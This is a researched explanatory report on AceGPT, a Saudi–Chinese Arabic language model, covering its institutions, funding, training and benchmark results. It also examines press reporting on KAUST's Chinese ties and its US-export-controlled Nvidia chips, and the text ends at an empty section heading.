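# AceGPT, the Saudi–Chinese Arabic language model, and US scrutiny of Saudi–China AI ties

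## What is AceGPT, and who made it?

AceGPT is a family of Arabic large language models that anyone may download. Researchers from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen) and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data released the first of them in September 2023. They took Llama 2, a model from the US company Meta, and trained it further on Arabic text, hoping to fit it to Arab culture and values as well as to the language. The first two models had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Both were small even in 2023, when Llama 2 was also available with 70 billion parameters.

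A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions and hold conversations. Each piece, called a token, is a word, part of a word or a single letter. Training a model means adjusting its parameters over billions of tokens, which requires AI chips, processors suited to this arithmetic. The best known, such as the A100 and H100, come from the US company Nvidia. The seller needs the US government's permission, called an export licence, to ship certain chips to certain countries or buyers.

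An academic model of this size made the news because of the chips and the licences. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in August 2023 Nvidia disclosed new limits on sales to "some Middle Eastern countries", without naming them. In *US-China 'tech war'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW, Christopher Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, said the main American worry was that Chinese firms might use the Middle East to get chips they could not otherwise buy. KAUST was then waiting for a new supercomputer with Nvidia chips. In *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023) reported for the Financial Times that people at the university feared its Chinese partnerships could prevent it from getting the machine, and AceGPT was their leading example of such a partnership.

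### The institutions and the lead researchers

KAUST opened in 2009 in Thuwal, on the Red Sea coast, as an international research university for science and technology. Its president in 2023 was Tony Chan, who began his academic career in computational mathematics. Chan took the post in September 2018 after nearly a decade as president of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to Arab News' *FaceOf* (2019).

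The Chinese partners overlap a good deal. CUHK-Shenzhen is a university in mainland China named after the older Chinese University of Hong Kong. A team led by Zhi-Quan Luo, a vice president of the university, set up the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data in March 2016, and Luo is the institute's director. In 2019 it became a Shenzhen city institute for fundamental research. Some AceGPT researchers also list an affiliation with the Shenzhen International Center for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, which is the institute's own branch in the city's Futian district, according to the institute's *Shenzhen International Center for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SICIAM)*.

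Jinchao Xu led the work at KAUST. Xu is an American-Chinese mathematician who studied at Peking University and Cornell, joined Pennsylvania State University in 1989 and became a full professor there in 1995, according to KAUST's *Prof. Jinchao Xu*. He specialises in numerical methods for partial differential equations, a field not closely related to language models. He heads a group on scientific computing and machine learning at KAUST, according to KAUST's *Scientific Computing and Machine Learning Research Group*. An undated staff profile, Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data's *XU, Jinchao*, lists him as "Advisor of Director" and gives an institute email address. The Wikipedia article *Jinchao Xu* adds that he founded and directed the KAUST Innovation Hub in Shenzhen. Second appointments are common among senior academics, but Xu's meant that the head of the Saudi team also had a formal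 tie to the Chinese partner.

Benyou Wang, of CUHK-Shenzhen and the Shenzhen institute, is the corresponding author (the contact for readers' questions) on the AceGPT paper and the two papers that followed.

### Who staffed and paid for the work

*AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists 20 authors, 15 with Shenzhen affiliations and five with KAUST. The three equal first authors were Huang Huang of the institute's mathematics centre, Fei Yu of CUHK-Shenzhen and Jianqing Zhu of KAUST. The team also thanks eleven KAUST graduate students by name for their part in the Arabic evaluations, so KAUST's contribution included people who could judge the quality of the Arabic.

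*Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer breakdown of who did what on version 2 of the model. Huang Huang, Juhao Liang and Zhenyang Cai, all with Shenzhen affiliations, handled pre-training, which uses most of the computing power. KAUST's researchers worked mainly on prompts, on collecting and cleaning data and on analysing results. Xu and Wang worked on the overall design with two Shenzhen colleagues. Work on the first model may have been divided differently, but three-quarters of its authors were in Shenzhen, so a similar split would not be surprising.

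The money came mostly from Chinese public bodies, at least by number of grants. In their acknowledgements Huang and colleagues list:

- a project of the Hetao Shenzhen-Hong Kong Science and Technology Innovation Cooperation Zone;
- the Shenzhen Science and Technology Program;
- Shenzhen's start-up funding for new doctorate holders;
- an internal project fund of the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data;
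- the Tianyuan Fund for Mathematics of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the national agency for basic research;
- the KAUST Baseline Research Fund.

The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show which country paid more. It comes from an April 2024 revision, and the Hetao grant has "2024" in its number, so that grant may well have arrived after the first models were released. KAUST's contribution came from its baseline fund, a name that suggests standing research money more than a grant for this project. That would fit what the university told Kerr and colleagues, that AceGPT was "an individual research project by one of our professors". Other documents make the project look more institutional. The model's licence, FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT Community License Agreement* (2023), lists KAUST as a joint distributor with CUHK-Shenzhen and the Shenzhen institute.

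### Releases

The team publishes its code on GitHub and its models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the name FreedomIntelligence. The release date depends on which event is counted. The team opened its code page, FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT* (2023), on 26 August 2023. It began uploading the larger model on 15 September and added a new set of files on 22 September, according to the change log of FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-13B* (2023). The licence lists 23 September as the release date, while the project page, Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data's *AceGPT*, lists 16 September as the launch date. Each size came as a base model and a chat model, which had extra training for conversation. Huang and colleagues formally published the paper in 2024 at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

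FreedomIntelligence's upload records suggest that version 1.5 followed in about spring 2024. Its model card, FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-v1.5-13B*, still lists Llama 2 as the base and adds a fourth developer, King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. The card cites a paper by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion*, which presents a model called AraLLaMA. The card and the paper report identical test scores for both model sizes (the 13B base model averages 40.95 on one Arabic exam test and 47.6 on another), so version 1.5 and AraLLaMA are almost certainly the same model. Researchers from two more Saudi universities, Prince Sattam bin Abdulaziz University and the University of Bisha, co-wrote the paper.

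Version 2 came out on 17 June 2024 with new sizes and new base models. FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-v2* (2024) lists the base of each model. The team switched to Meta's newer Llama 3 for the 8B and 70B models and used Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for the 32B model, the only one in the family with a Chinese base. The Shenzhen institute had planned to release 7B, 13B, 32B and 70B models by the end of 2024, and version 2 made all four sizes available six months early.

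| Version | Released | Parameters | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT | September 2023 | 7B, 13B | Llama 2 (Meta, US) |
| AceGPT v1.5, or AraLLaMA | about spring 2024 | 7B, 13B | Llama 2 (Meta, US) |
| AceGPT v2 | June 2024 | 8B, 70B | Llama 3 (Meta, US) |
| AceGPT v2 | June 2024 | 32B | Qwen1.5 (Alibaba, China) |

AceGPT is open in the sense that anyone can download, change and share the models, but the 2023 licence forbids using AceGPT or its output to improve other language models and requires users to obey trade-compliance law. A company with more than 700 million monthly users must request a separate licence from the Shenzhen institute, and the agreement gives KAUST no say in the decision. Few companies are that large, so the clause matters little in practice, but it does show that the Shenzhen institute held the commercial rights.

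On its project page, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data states that AceGPT serves Chinese enterprises expanding into the Middle East by giving them Arabic model technology and helping to adapt Chinese software and hardware to the market there. It offers these enterprises paid or partnered access to the model over the internet, joint projects and joint ventures. It also lists applications for national-level projects in both China and Saudi Arabia among the project's outputs. In the research paper, however, Huang and colleagues restrict the model to academic use for the time being because they had not tested it for bias or misinformation. The project page treats the end of 2024 as still to come, so it probably dates from some months after the first release, and the institute may have developed its commercial plan in between. The plan is the institute's, and KAUST's own announcements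 about Shenzhen mention commercialising research and benefits to the Kingdom, but not helping Chinese firms enter the region.

### KAUST's ties with China in 2023

AceGPT appeared during a year of frequent contact between KAUST and Shenzhen. KAUST announced that Chan took a delegation of ten to the city in March 2023 and signed agreements with eight organisations, including the Southern University of Science and Technology, the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, a research institute of Tsinghua University and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. The agreements covered technology transfer, exchanges of people and joint laboratories, and Chan spoke of bringing innovation at KAUST up to "Shenzhen speed". On 20 March he hosted a dinner in Shenzhen for more than 150 alumni and friends of the university, according to KAUST (2023).

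Shenzhen's mayor, Qin Weizhong, made the return visit to KAUST's campus with 50 delegates on 14 September, the day before the first AceGPT files went online. KAUST signed memorandums with several of the delegates' institutions, including CUHK-Shenzhen and the Shenzhen institute. It called these alliances part of a central pillar of its new strategy. The Chinese ambassador and about 200 people from Saudi ministries and private companies then attended an event in Riyadh.

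Two of that day's agreements are directly relevant to AceGPT. KAUST and CUHK-Shenzhen agreed to run a five-year programme in which students earn a doctorate from both universities, CUHK reported. KAUST and the Shenzhen institute also opened a joint laboratory for scientific computing and machine learning. Luo signed for the institute and Pierre Magistretti, KAUST's vice president for research, signed for the university, while the mayor and Chan watched, according to the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Xu became the laboratory's director. Its remit covers basic theory, algorithms and applications in energy, biology, materials, medicine and AI.

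In the same announcement, CUHK presented AceGPT as the joint work of the three institutions and as a model for Arabic, Chinese and English. The claim about Chinese is doubtful for the 2023 models, whose further pre-training used only Arabic and English text. The first AceGPT paper does not acknowledge the joint laboratory, but in the two later papers Zhu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues each write that they worked "under the platform of" the laboratory. So KAUST's description of AceGPT as one professor's individual project, whether or not it was accurate in September 2023, does not fit the 2024 versions, which came out of a laboratory that KAUST's leadership had helped to open.

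KAUST also had many students and researchers from mainland China. In its release on the March agreements, KAUST said they made up about 20% of students, 34% of postdoctoral researchers (scientists on fixed-term posts after their doctorate) and 9% of faculty, and called them a growing group. The same percentages had appeared in December 2022 in *Why Chinese talent and collaboration is central to KAUST's success* (2022), a China Daily article written in the university's voice, so they are not evidence of growth during 2023. They do show that Chinese researchers were a large part of KAUST's junior scientific workforce before AceGPT existed. The article also mentions memorandums with Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese investment firm, and with the technology company Huawei. The Huawei memorandum covers AI in bioinformatics and health, as well as batteries and 6G.

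In *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Al-Sudairi, Hai and Alahmad (2023) found that Saudi priorities were steering the scientific relationship. According to DW's summary, they also traced KAUST's growing cooperation with mainland Chinese research bodies to personal links formed at the university. Xu's several positions are a very clear example of such links.

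## How was AceGPT trained, and how good was it?

Huang and colleagues built AceGPT to solve what they call the localization issue, in which a model can write correct Arabic but still answer as though its user lived in the United States. They blame training data translated from English. Developers often use translated questions and answers to teach non-English models to converse, and the people and places in this data are mostly Western. In Alpaca, a widely used English dataset, the most frequent names include John Smith, Alice and Harry Potter.

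To measure the problem, the team asked several models 20 Arabic questions, such as which historical stories are most famous and which people we should remember, and counted the names in the answers. Jais-13B, a rival Arabic and English model from Abu Dhabi that came out two weeks before AceGPT, named 25 people, of whom only three (12%) were Arabic. The share was 27% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39% for GPT-4, both from the US company OpenAI, and 50% for AceGPT (31 of 62). Asked about holy books, saints and holy places, Jais described the Bible and never mentioned the Qur'an.

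The counts are small, and the gap nearly disappears for places, where AceGPT reached 29% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 27%. A higher share of Arabic names also doesn't make an answer better. But the test does show that Jais had a Western slant, which is odd for a model made for Arabic speakers.

### The training recipe

The team first continued Llama 2's pre-training on Arabic text from Wikipedia, web crawls and a collection published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They mixed in English text to preserve what the model had already learned. They trained the 7B model on 30 billion tokens, 19.2 billion of them Arabic. The 13B model got only 10 billion, 6 billion of them Arabic, because the team was short of computing power, with 24 Nvidia A100 chips for this stage. To save more computing power, they kept Llama 2's vocabulary, which covers Arabic only as single letters, so AceGPT processes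 most Arabic words letter by letter.

Even this small amount of Arabic helped. The team tested the models on ACVA (Arabic Cultural and Value Alignment), its own set of over 8,000 yes-or-no questions about Arab culture. Further pre-training raised the 7B model's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, from 51.4% to 68.3%, and the 13B model's from 65.7% to 76.2%.

The team then fine-tuned the model to answer questions rather than just predict text. They collected about 43,000 Arabic questions from Quora and had GPT-4 answer them in Arabic, because GPT-4 adapts its answers to the language of the question. Asked in English whether a woman is forbidden to confess her love to a man, GPT-4 replied that social norms have evolved. Asked in Arabic, it replied that Islam allows this if she does it decently and respectfully. The team also translated the questions from three English data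 sets and had GPT-4 write new Arabic answers to them. The "local" answers therefore reflect GPT-4's approximation of what Arabic speakers would want to hear, not the work of Arab authors. In a smaller trial, adding the Quora questions to translated Alpaca data raised the ACVA score from 50.5% to 65.5%, while adding ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT, lowered it to 38.6%.

The last stage was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model towards answers that another AI model prefers. The team sampled pairs of answers to the Quora questions from its fine-tuned 7B model and asked GPT-4 which was better. GPT-4 chose the first answer about 80% of the time, so the team asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 chose the same answer both times. That left 12,000 pairs from some 40,000 questions. In a check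 on 800 examples, GPT-4's preferences correlated with human ones at 0.84, which makes them a reasonable substitute for human labels. The team added 12,000 English pairs with human labels, partly to keep the model from learning GPT-4's quirks.

With these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Its training minimises this loss:

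L = −E[log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d))]

Here x is the question, c the answer that GPT-4 chose, d the answer it rejected, r the reward and E the average over all pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that c is the better answer. If both answers get the same reward, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on this difference, so the reward model learns to rank answers and has no absolute standard of quality.

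AceGPT then answered another 30,000 Quora questions, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization made the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse ones less likely. To limit each update, the algorithm gives no extra credit for moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its old value in the rewarded direction. This keeps the model from shifting sharply towards answers that the reward model overrates.

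RLAIF raised the 7B model's ACVA score from 42.5% to 69.5%, but the 13B model's only from 74.2% to 75.0%. The 7B base model had already reached 68.3% when it was given sample questions first, so it probably had the knowledge before RLAIF, which mostly restored its ability to give a usable yes or no.

### What the team's own tests showed

On ACVA, AceGPT-13B scored 75.0%, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.6% and far above Jais-13B's 61.4%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated the questions and the answer key. The team gave it about 50 topics, such as Arabic clothing or Islamic law, and asked for 200 statements on each, half of them false. One false statement is that the agal, the cord that holds a headscarf in place, is a traditional shoe. Arabic speakers then corrected a subset of 2,486 questions, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.0% and AceGPT-13B scored 74.6%. The near-tie on the full set therefore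 depends partly on errors in the uncorrected questions.

The team tested open-ended answers with Arabic Vicuna-80, a set of 80 general questions that GPT-4 translated into Arabic and native speakers polished. GPT-4 scored AceGPT's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers side by side, each from 1 to 10. AceGPT-13B's scores were 100.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and Jais-13B's were 75.4%.

This result deserves the least weight because GPT-4 wrote most of the fine-tuning answers, chose the preferred answers for RLAIF and then graded the outcome. The team also used the same criteria in both prompts, asking for answers that follow "Arabic culture, customs, beliefs, and laws". A model trained on GPT-4's answers and preferences should score well when GPT-4 grades it, regardless of what Arabic speakers think of it.

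The team also had three Arabic speakers compare the models' answers to the same 80 questions. AceGPT-13B won 16.3% of the comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo, tied 57.1% and lost 26.6%. Most of the ties came from one rater, who marked 74 of the 80 questions as ties. Without that rater, AceGPT won 22%, tied 39% and lost 39%. Against Jais-13B, AceGPT-13B won 83% of comparisons, and each rater gave it between 65 and 68 wins out of 80. It also beat the much larger Jais-30B, winning 65% of comparisons and losing 20%. These ratings support the claim that AceGPT was a better conversational model than Jais in 2023, but not that it matched GPT-3.5 Turbo.

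Results on factual knowledge were mixed. The main test was Arabic MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that GPT-3.5 Turbo translated from English. The text of Huang and colleagues' paper gives AceGPT-13B's accuracy as 37.26%, but the results table gives 40.45%. Zhu and colleagues later repeated the higher figure, so the lower one is probably left over from an earlier draft. With either figure, AceGPT-13B beat the other open models (Jais-30B scored 36.27%) but trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo (49.07%). These scores are for base models. Among chat models, which people use, Jais-13B led AceGPT by 41.1% to 35.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because Jais was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

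The AceGPT paper ranks the model second on ALUE, an older set of Arabic language tasks, using an average that includes a diagnostic task. The official leaderboard leaves that task out, and by its score AceGPT was third, behind a model with only 369 million parameters.

The team also did not test AceGPT's reasoning or check it for bias and misinformation. It restricted the model to academic use because the bias and misinformation tests had not been done. Their absence is more serious than the lack of reasoning tests for a project about values, since a model can correctly describe an agal and still produce sectarian abuse or false medical advice.

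### Retests

When Zhu and colleagues scored the same chat models again for the AraLLaMA paper, AceGPT did worse:

| Chat model | All of ACVA, Huang and colleagues | All of ACVA, Zhu and colleagues | Corrected subset, Huang and colleagues | Corrected subset, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-7B | 69.5% | 53.1% | 70.0% | 53.9% |
| AceGPT-13B | 75.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| Jais-13B | 61.4% | 61.4% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
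| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.6% | 76.9% | 79.0% | 74.5% |

Jais-13B's results are nearly identical in the two papers, so a general change in the test can't easily explain the fall in AceGPT's score. Zhu and colleagues offer no explanation. They also tested Jais-30B, which the first paper had left out of this comparison because it did not answer in the required form. It scored 72.4%, above AceGPT-13B's new figure. On translated MMLU, however, Jais-13B's score fell, from 41.1% to 19.5%, because it refused to answer many questions. Scores like these depend heavily on how testers pose the questions and interpret the answers.

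A better check came from outside the team. *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li et al., 2024) contains 14,575 Arabic questions, mostly from school exams, from eight Arab countries. None were translated, and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 wrote them. AceGPT-13B's chat version got 52.6% right, against 54.8% for Jais-13B, 57.7% for GPT-3.5, 62.3% for Jais-30B and 72.5% for GPT-4. Guessing would give 29.0%. Koto, Li and a third co-author had worked on Jais, so the test isn't fully independent, though another co-author later co-authored the AraLLaMA paper. The two-point gap between the 13B models is also small, given that about 4% of a checked sample of questions had doubtful answer keys.

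In the same results, Llama 2's 13B base model scored 36.1% and AceGPT's scored 46.1%, a gain of ten points from only 10 billion tokens of extra pre-training. But BLOOMZ, an older 7-billion-parameter multilingual model with no special focus on Arabic, scored 47.8%. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) also reports that BLOOMZ scored higher than AceGPT-13B in four of five subject areas.

### AraLLaMA's larger vocabulary

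AceGPT was slow because it spelled Arabic words out letter by letter, and each extra token made the user wait longer. On a sample of 39 million Arabic words, Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's vocabulary, which AceGPT shares, needs 5.38 tokens per word, compared with 1.93 for Jais and 1.71 for AraLLaMA. In a speed test, Llama 2 and AraLLaMA both produced about 30 tokens a second, which came to 4.6 Arabic words a second for Llama 2 and 20.4 for AraLLaMA.

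The new vocabulary comes from byte pair encoding, a standard method that starts with single letters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats. Developers normally finish this before training begins. Adding thousands of new tokens at once to an existing model is risky, because it has not been trained on them and they suddenly appear throughout its training text. Zhu and colleagues instead added 12,800 Arabic word pieces over 16 stages. The running total was 0, 1, 2, 4, then kept doubling to 8,192 and ended at 12,800. Each new piece started with the average of its parts' internal representations, so that it had some meaning from the start. Each stage used 30 billion tokens of text, and the Arabic share rose from 30% to 90%.

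Doubling kept unfamiliar tokens to at most 12% of the text. If the team had added equal batches of 853 pieces instead, the share would have been 67% after the first batch.

It is less certain whether the gradual method also makes a better model, because the evidence is one trial on a very small model and the advantage was about two points. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on TinyLLaMA, which has 1 billion parameters, using 1,024 new pieces. After fine-tuning, the gradual version scored 40.7% on ArabicMMLU, the all-at-once version 38.5% and the original 36.5%. Before fine-tuning, the two expanded versions scored 27.3% and 27.0%, both below what guessing would give.

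AraLLaMA can't settle the question, because the team also changed much else. They used Huawei chips to train it on 480 billion tokens in these stages, nearly 50 times what AceGPT-13B had received. Yet the 13B base model improved only from 46.1% to 47.6% on ArabicMMLU. The chat version improved far more, from 52.6% to 61.7%, which put it ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo and roughly level with Jais-30B. Its fine-tuning data included 733,419 new machine-written exercises, many of them multiple-choice questions, which probably account for most of the gain. The clear benefit of the larger vocabulary is speed. Native speakers had judged AceGPT's conversation, but none evaluated AraLLaMA.

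### AceGPT among later Arabic models

Researchers who still compare AceGPT with current models mostly use version 2, and its 32B model has performed best. On Arabic science questions in *3LM* (2025), the chat version of that model scored 90.2%, ahead of a 30B Jais model (79.0%) and close to Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters (92.6%). The 8B model did poorly in *BALSAM* (2025), where another language model graded the answers. It averaged 1.36, against 1.53 for a 13B Jais model and 1.80 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Large general models such as GPT-4o beat the smaller Arabic models by wide margins on that benchmark.

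*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is the broadest recent comparison. It removed faulty questions from existing Arabic tests and ran open models on the rest. The field now includes Fanar, from Qatar, and ALLaM, a Saudi model published by the state-owned company Humain.

| Model | Parameters | Average | Culture |
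|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 (UAE) | 70B | 65.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba, China) | 72B | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta, US) | 70B | 64.0 | 77.7 |
| AceGPT v2 | 32B | 61.1 | 77.0 |
| Jais 2 (UAE) | 8B | 57.9 | 71.2 |
| Fanar 1 (Qatar) | 9B | 56.8 | 72.8 |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | 7B | 56.5 | 63.9 |

AceGPT came fourth of the 14 models in AlQadi and colleagues' main results and first among those with fewer than 70 billion parameters. It had the best score on questions from the Saudi General Aptitude Test. These are good results for a model from June 2024, but the overall ranking overstates AceGPT's lead over ALLaM, which is less than a quarter of its size. ALLaM was ahead on ArabicMMLU (72.5 to 70.6) and on two of the three culture tests, but a very low score on the third pulled down its average. The main results also don't include Qwen1.5, the base for the 32B AceGPT model, so it is unclear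 how much of the performance comes from the AceGPT team's Arabic training.

The original models are weak in dialect. Huang and colleagues treated Arab culture as uniform and acknowledged that this overlooks differences within it. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2023 models on idioms and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. Given a sentence and two translations, one literal and one correct, AceGPT-13B's chat version chose correctly 51.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 62.1%. With six worked examples, AceGPT rose to 67.5% and GPT-4.1 to 98.0%.

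The AceGPT team's culture test, ACVA, has stayed in use longer than its first models. Qatari researchers still used it in *Fanar 2.0* (2026), where their new 27B model scored highest of the models they tested. Adapting someone else's open model also remains a common approach. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) lists an adapted Qwen2.5 as the top entry on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, with an average of 75.9. The paper's own model, an adapted version of the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, reached 80.2.

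The newest family of Arabic models, *Jais 3*, came out in November 2026. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic. The developers also continued pre-training an existing model, K2 Horizon, but they did not need AraLLaMA's vocabulary method because about a quarter of the text used to build K2 Horizon's vocabulary was already Arabic.

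## What was reported about Chinese researchers and KAUST's chips, and does the evidence bear it out?

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported on KAUST's purchase of AI chips, and in October it reported on whether the university's Chinese partnerships could stop the chips from arriving. Both articles relied mainly on anonymous sources at or close to KAUST.

### The August article

Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through KAUST, according to Today in the Markets' copy of the August Financial Times article *Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions*. Two people close to the university's AI laboratories said the chips would arrive by the end of 2023 and were worth about $120 million. That figure equals 3,000 times the article's price of $40,000 per chip, so it may be an estimate rather than the contract price. KAUST also owned at least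 200 of the older A100s, according to people close to the university. Its new supercomputer, Shaheen III, was to have 700 Grace Hoppers, Nvidia units that combine an ordinary processor with an AI chip. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, printed the same numbers but took them from the Financial Times, so it does not confirm them independently.

The H100s and the Grace Hoppers were probably a single purchase. The finished Shaheen III has 2,800 Grace Hoppers, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025), and the AI chip in each belongs to the same generation as the H100. That total is close to 3,000 and exactly four times 700. Some sources may have rounded the number of chips while others counted nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) with four chips each. If this inference from the numbers is right, KAUST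 was waiting for about 2,800 advanced chips, not 3,700.

Several sources told the August article's reporters that KAUST would use the new chips to build its own large language model, similar to GPT-4. The university's Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics lab was developing the model, and most of the lab's staff were Chinese. Two KAUST sources said many Chinese AI specialists had chosen the university because they could not study or work in the US, having graduated from universities on the US entity list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

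The planned model was probably not AceGPT. The sources described a model on the scale of GPT-4 that would use chips KAUST did not yet have. AceGPT was small and came out the next month, and Xu, who led the work on it at KAUST, heads a different research group.

### The October article and KAUST's reply

An October article by Kerr and colleagues mentioned AceGPT itself. It reported that people at KAUST who were trying to obtain the chips thought the university had to limit its cooperation with China to be sure of getting them. One said that many of those involved had raised the matter with the leadership and "don't want to upset the US government". A staff member said that Chinese universities offered cheaper interns and students for routine work, including testing AI chips and sorting data. The article also mentioned an essay that KAUST's president, Tony Chan, had co-written for *Foreign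 Policy* the month before, whose title called on America to stop trying to prevent China's rise.

None of this shows that the US government objected to AceGPT. Kerr and colleagues quoted no US official on the model, and wrote only that Western officials had long worried about technology passing between their Gulf allies and China. The people at KAUST were well placed to know how much the supercomputer depended on American goodwill, but nothing in the article suggests that they knew what the US government thought of AceGPT. They worried about how the partnership looked, so their fear didn't depend on whether the model used restricted chips. KAUST's next president later took a similar view, indicating that the university would cut ties with China if they endangered its access to US chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

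KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and that the model "had not been run on Kaust supercomputer Shaheen II". It said it had relations with many countries and bought AI chips for its own academic community, for projects of significance to the Kingdom. It said research partners could not use its supercomputers or other computing infrastructure without "strict, internationally compliant controls". The university also said it complied with US export rules and had a monitoring framework that met the requirements for operating Shaheen III. According to KAUST, only the system administrator at its Core Labs and teams from the US company Hewlett Packard Enterprise had physical and system-software access to that machine.

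KAUST said it had hired Hewlett Packard Enterprise to deliver Shaheen III and that the company had chosen Nvidia's chips, so the university was not buying from Nvidia directly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it was monitoring export controls and would serve its customers in line with US government guidelines. KAUST had not yet received the chips, although the August article used the word "bought". AceGPT was already public by then, so the team can't have trained the first models on those chips.

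The statement about Shaheen II is almost certainly true, but it settles very little because that machine had no AI chips. It dated from 2015 and had 6,174 nodes, each with two ordinary Intel processors, according to KAUST's *Shaheen II*. KAUST's user guide *Shaheen II Get Started* (2024) still listed the same processors in March 2024. In theory, the 24 A100s that the AceGPT team used can do about as many operations a second as all of Shaheen II (7.5 quadrillion against 7.2 quadrillion). The A100s do so with less precise numbers, but these are good enough for language models, so the team had no reason to use Shaheen II.

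KAUST also had a more suitable machine, a separate cluster called Ibex. An undated web page from a KAUST laboratory lists 248 A100s in Ibex, all with 80 gigabytes of memory, like those the AceGPT team used. The page mentions that Shaheen II was retired in April 2024, so the count may date from after AceGPT. But the August article's figure of at least 200 A100s suggests that KAUST already had most of them in 2023. In the reply that Kerr and colleagues printed, KAUST did not say whether AceGPT had run on Ibex.

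### Whose chips trained AceGPT?

Huang and colleagues do not say who owned the 24 A100s they used. They thank their funders but no computing centre. The chips could have been part of Ibex, or the Shenzhen partners could have bought them before the US restricted sales to China in 2022. The team could also have rented them.

The team cut the 13B model's training short for lack of computing power, which weakly suggests that it did not have free use of Ibex. Two hundred A100s could have trained that model on 30 billion tokens, as many as the 7B model got, in a little over a day. But universities ration shared clusters, so even a KAUST team might have received only 24 chips.

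It is possible to estimate how much computing the models needed. A standard rule of thumb is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training AceGPT-7B on 30 billion tokens therefore took about 6 × 7 billion × 30 billion operations, or 1.3 × 10^21. The 13B model had more parameters but was trained on fewer tokens and needed about 0.8 × 10^21, for a total of about 2 × 10^21.

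Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for this kind of work and the H100 at about 989 trillion. Training runs reach only part of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the rated speed, 24 A100s do about 3 × 10^15 operations a second and would finish both AceGPT models in about eight days, or 16 days at 20%. The table assumes 40% throughout and includes AraLLaMA.

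| Model | Tokens | Operations | On 24 A100s | On 200 A100s | On 3,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-7B | 30 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | 4.9 days | 14 hours | 18 minutes |
| AceGPT-13B | 10 billion | 0.8 × 10^21 | 3.0 days | 9 hours | 11 minutes |
| AraLLaMA-7B | 480 billion | 20 × 10^21 | 78 days | 9 days | 4.7 hours |
| AraLLaMA-13B | 480 billion | 37 × 10^21 | 145 days | 17 days | 8.8 hours |

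These estimates cover only pre-training, but the later stages were even smaller, and Huang and colleagues ran them on seven or eight A100s at a time.

AceGPT therefore did not need the chips on order. The 3,000 H100s could have done all of its pre-training in about half an hour. It was a small job even by 2023 standards. According to the August article, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon model on 384 A100s for two months, which is over a hundred times the chip time AceGPT used. A machine the size of Shaheen III is useful for much larger models, or for hundreds of researchers working at once.

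### AraLLaMA's Huawei chips

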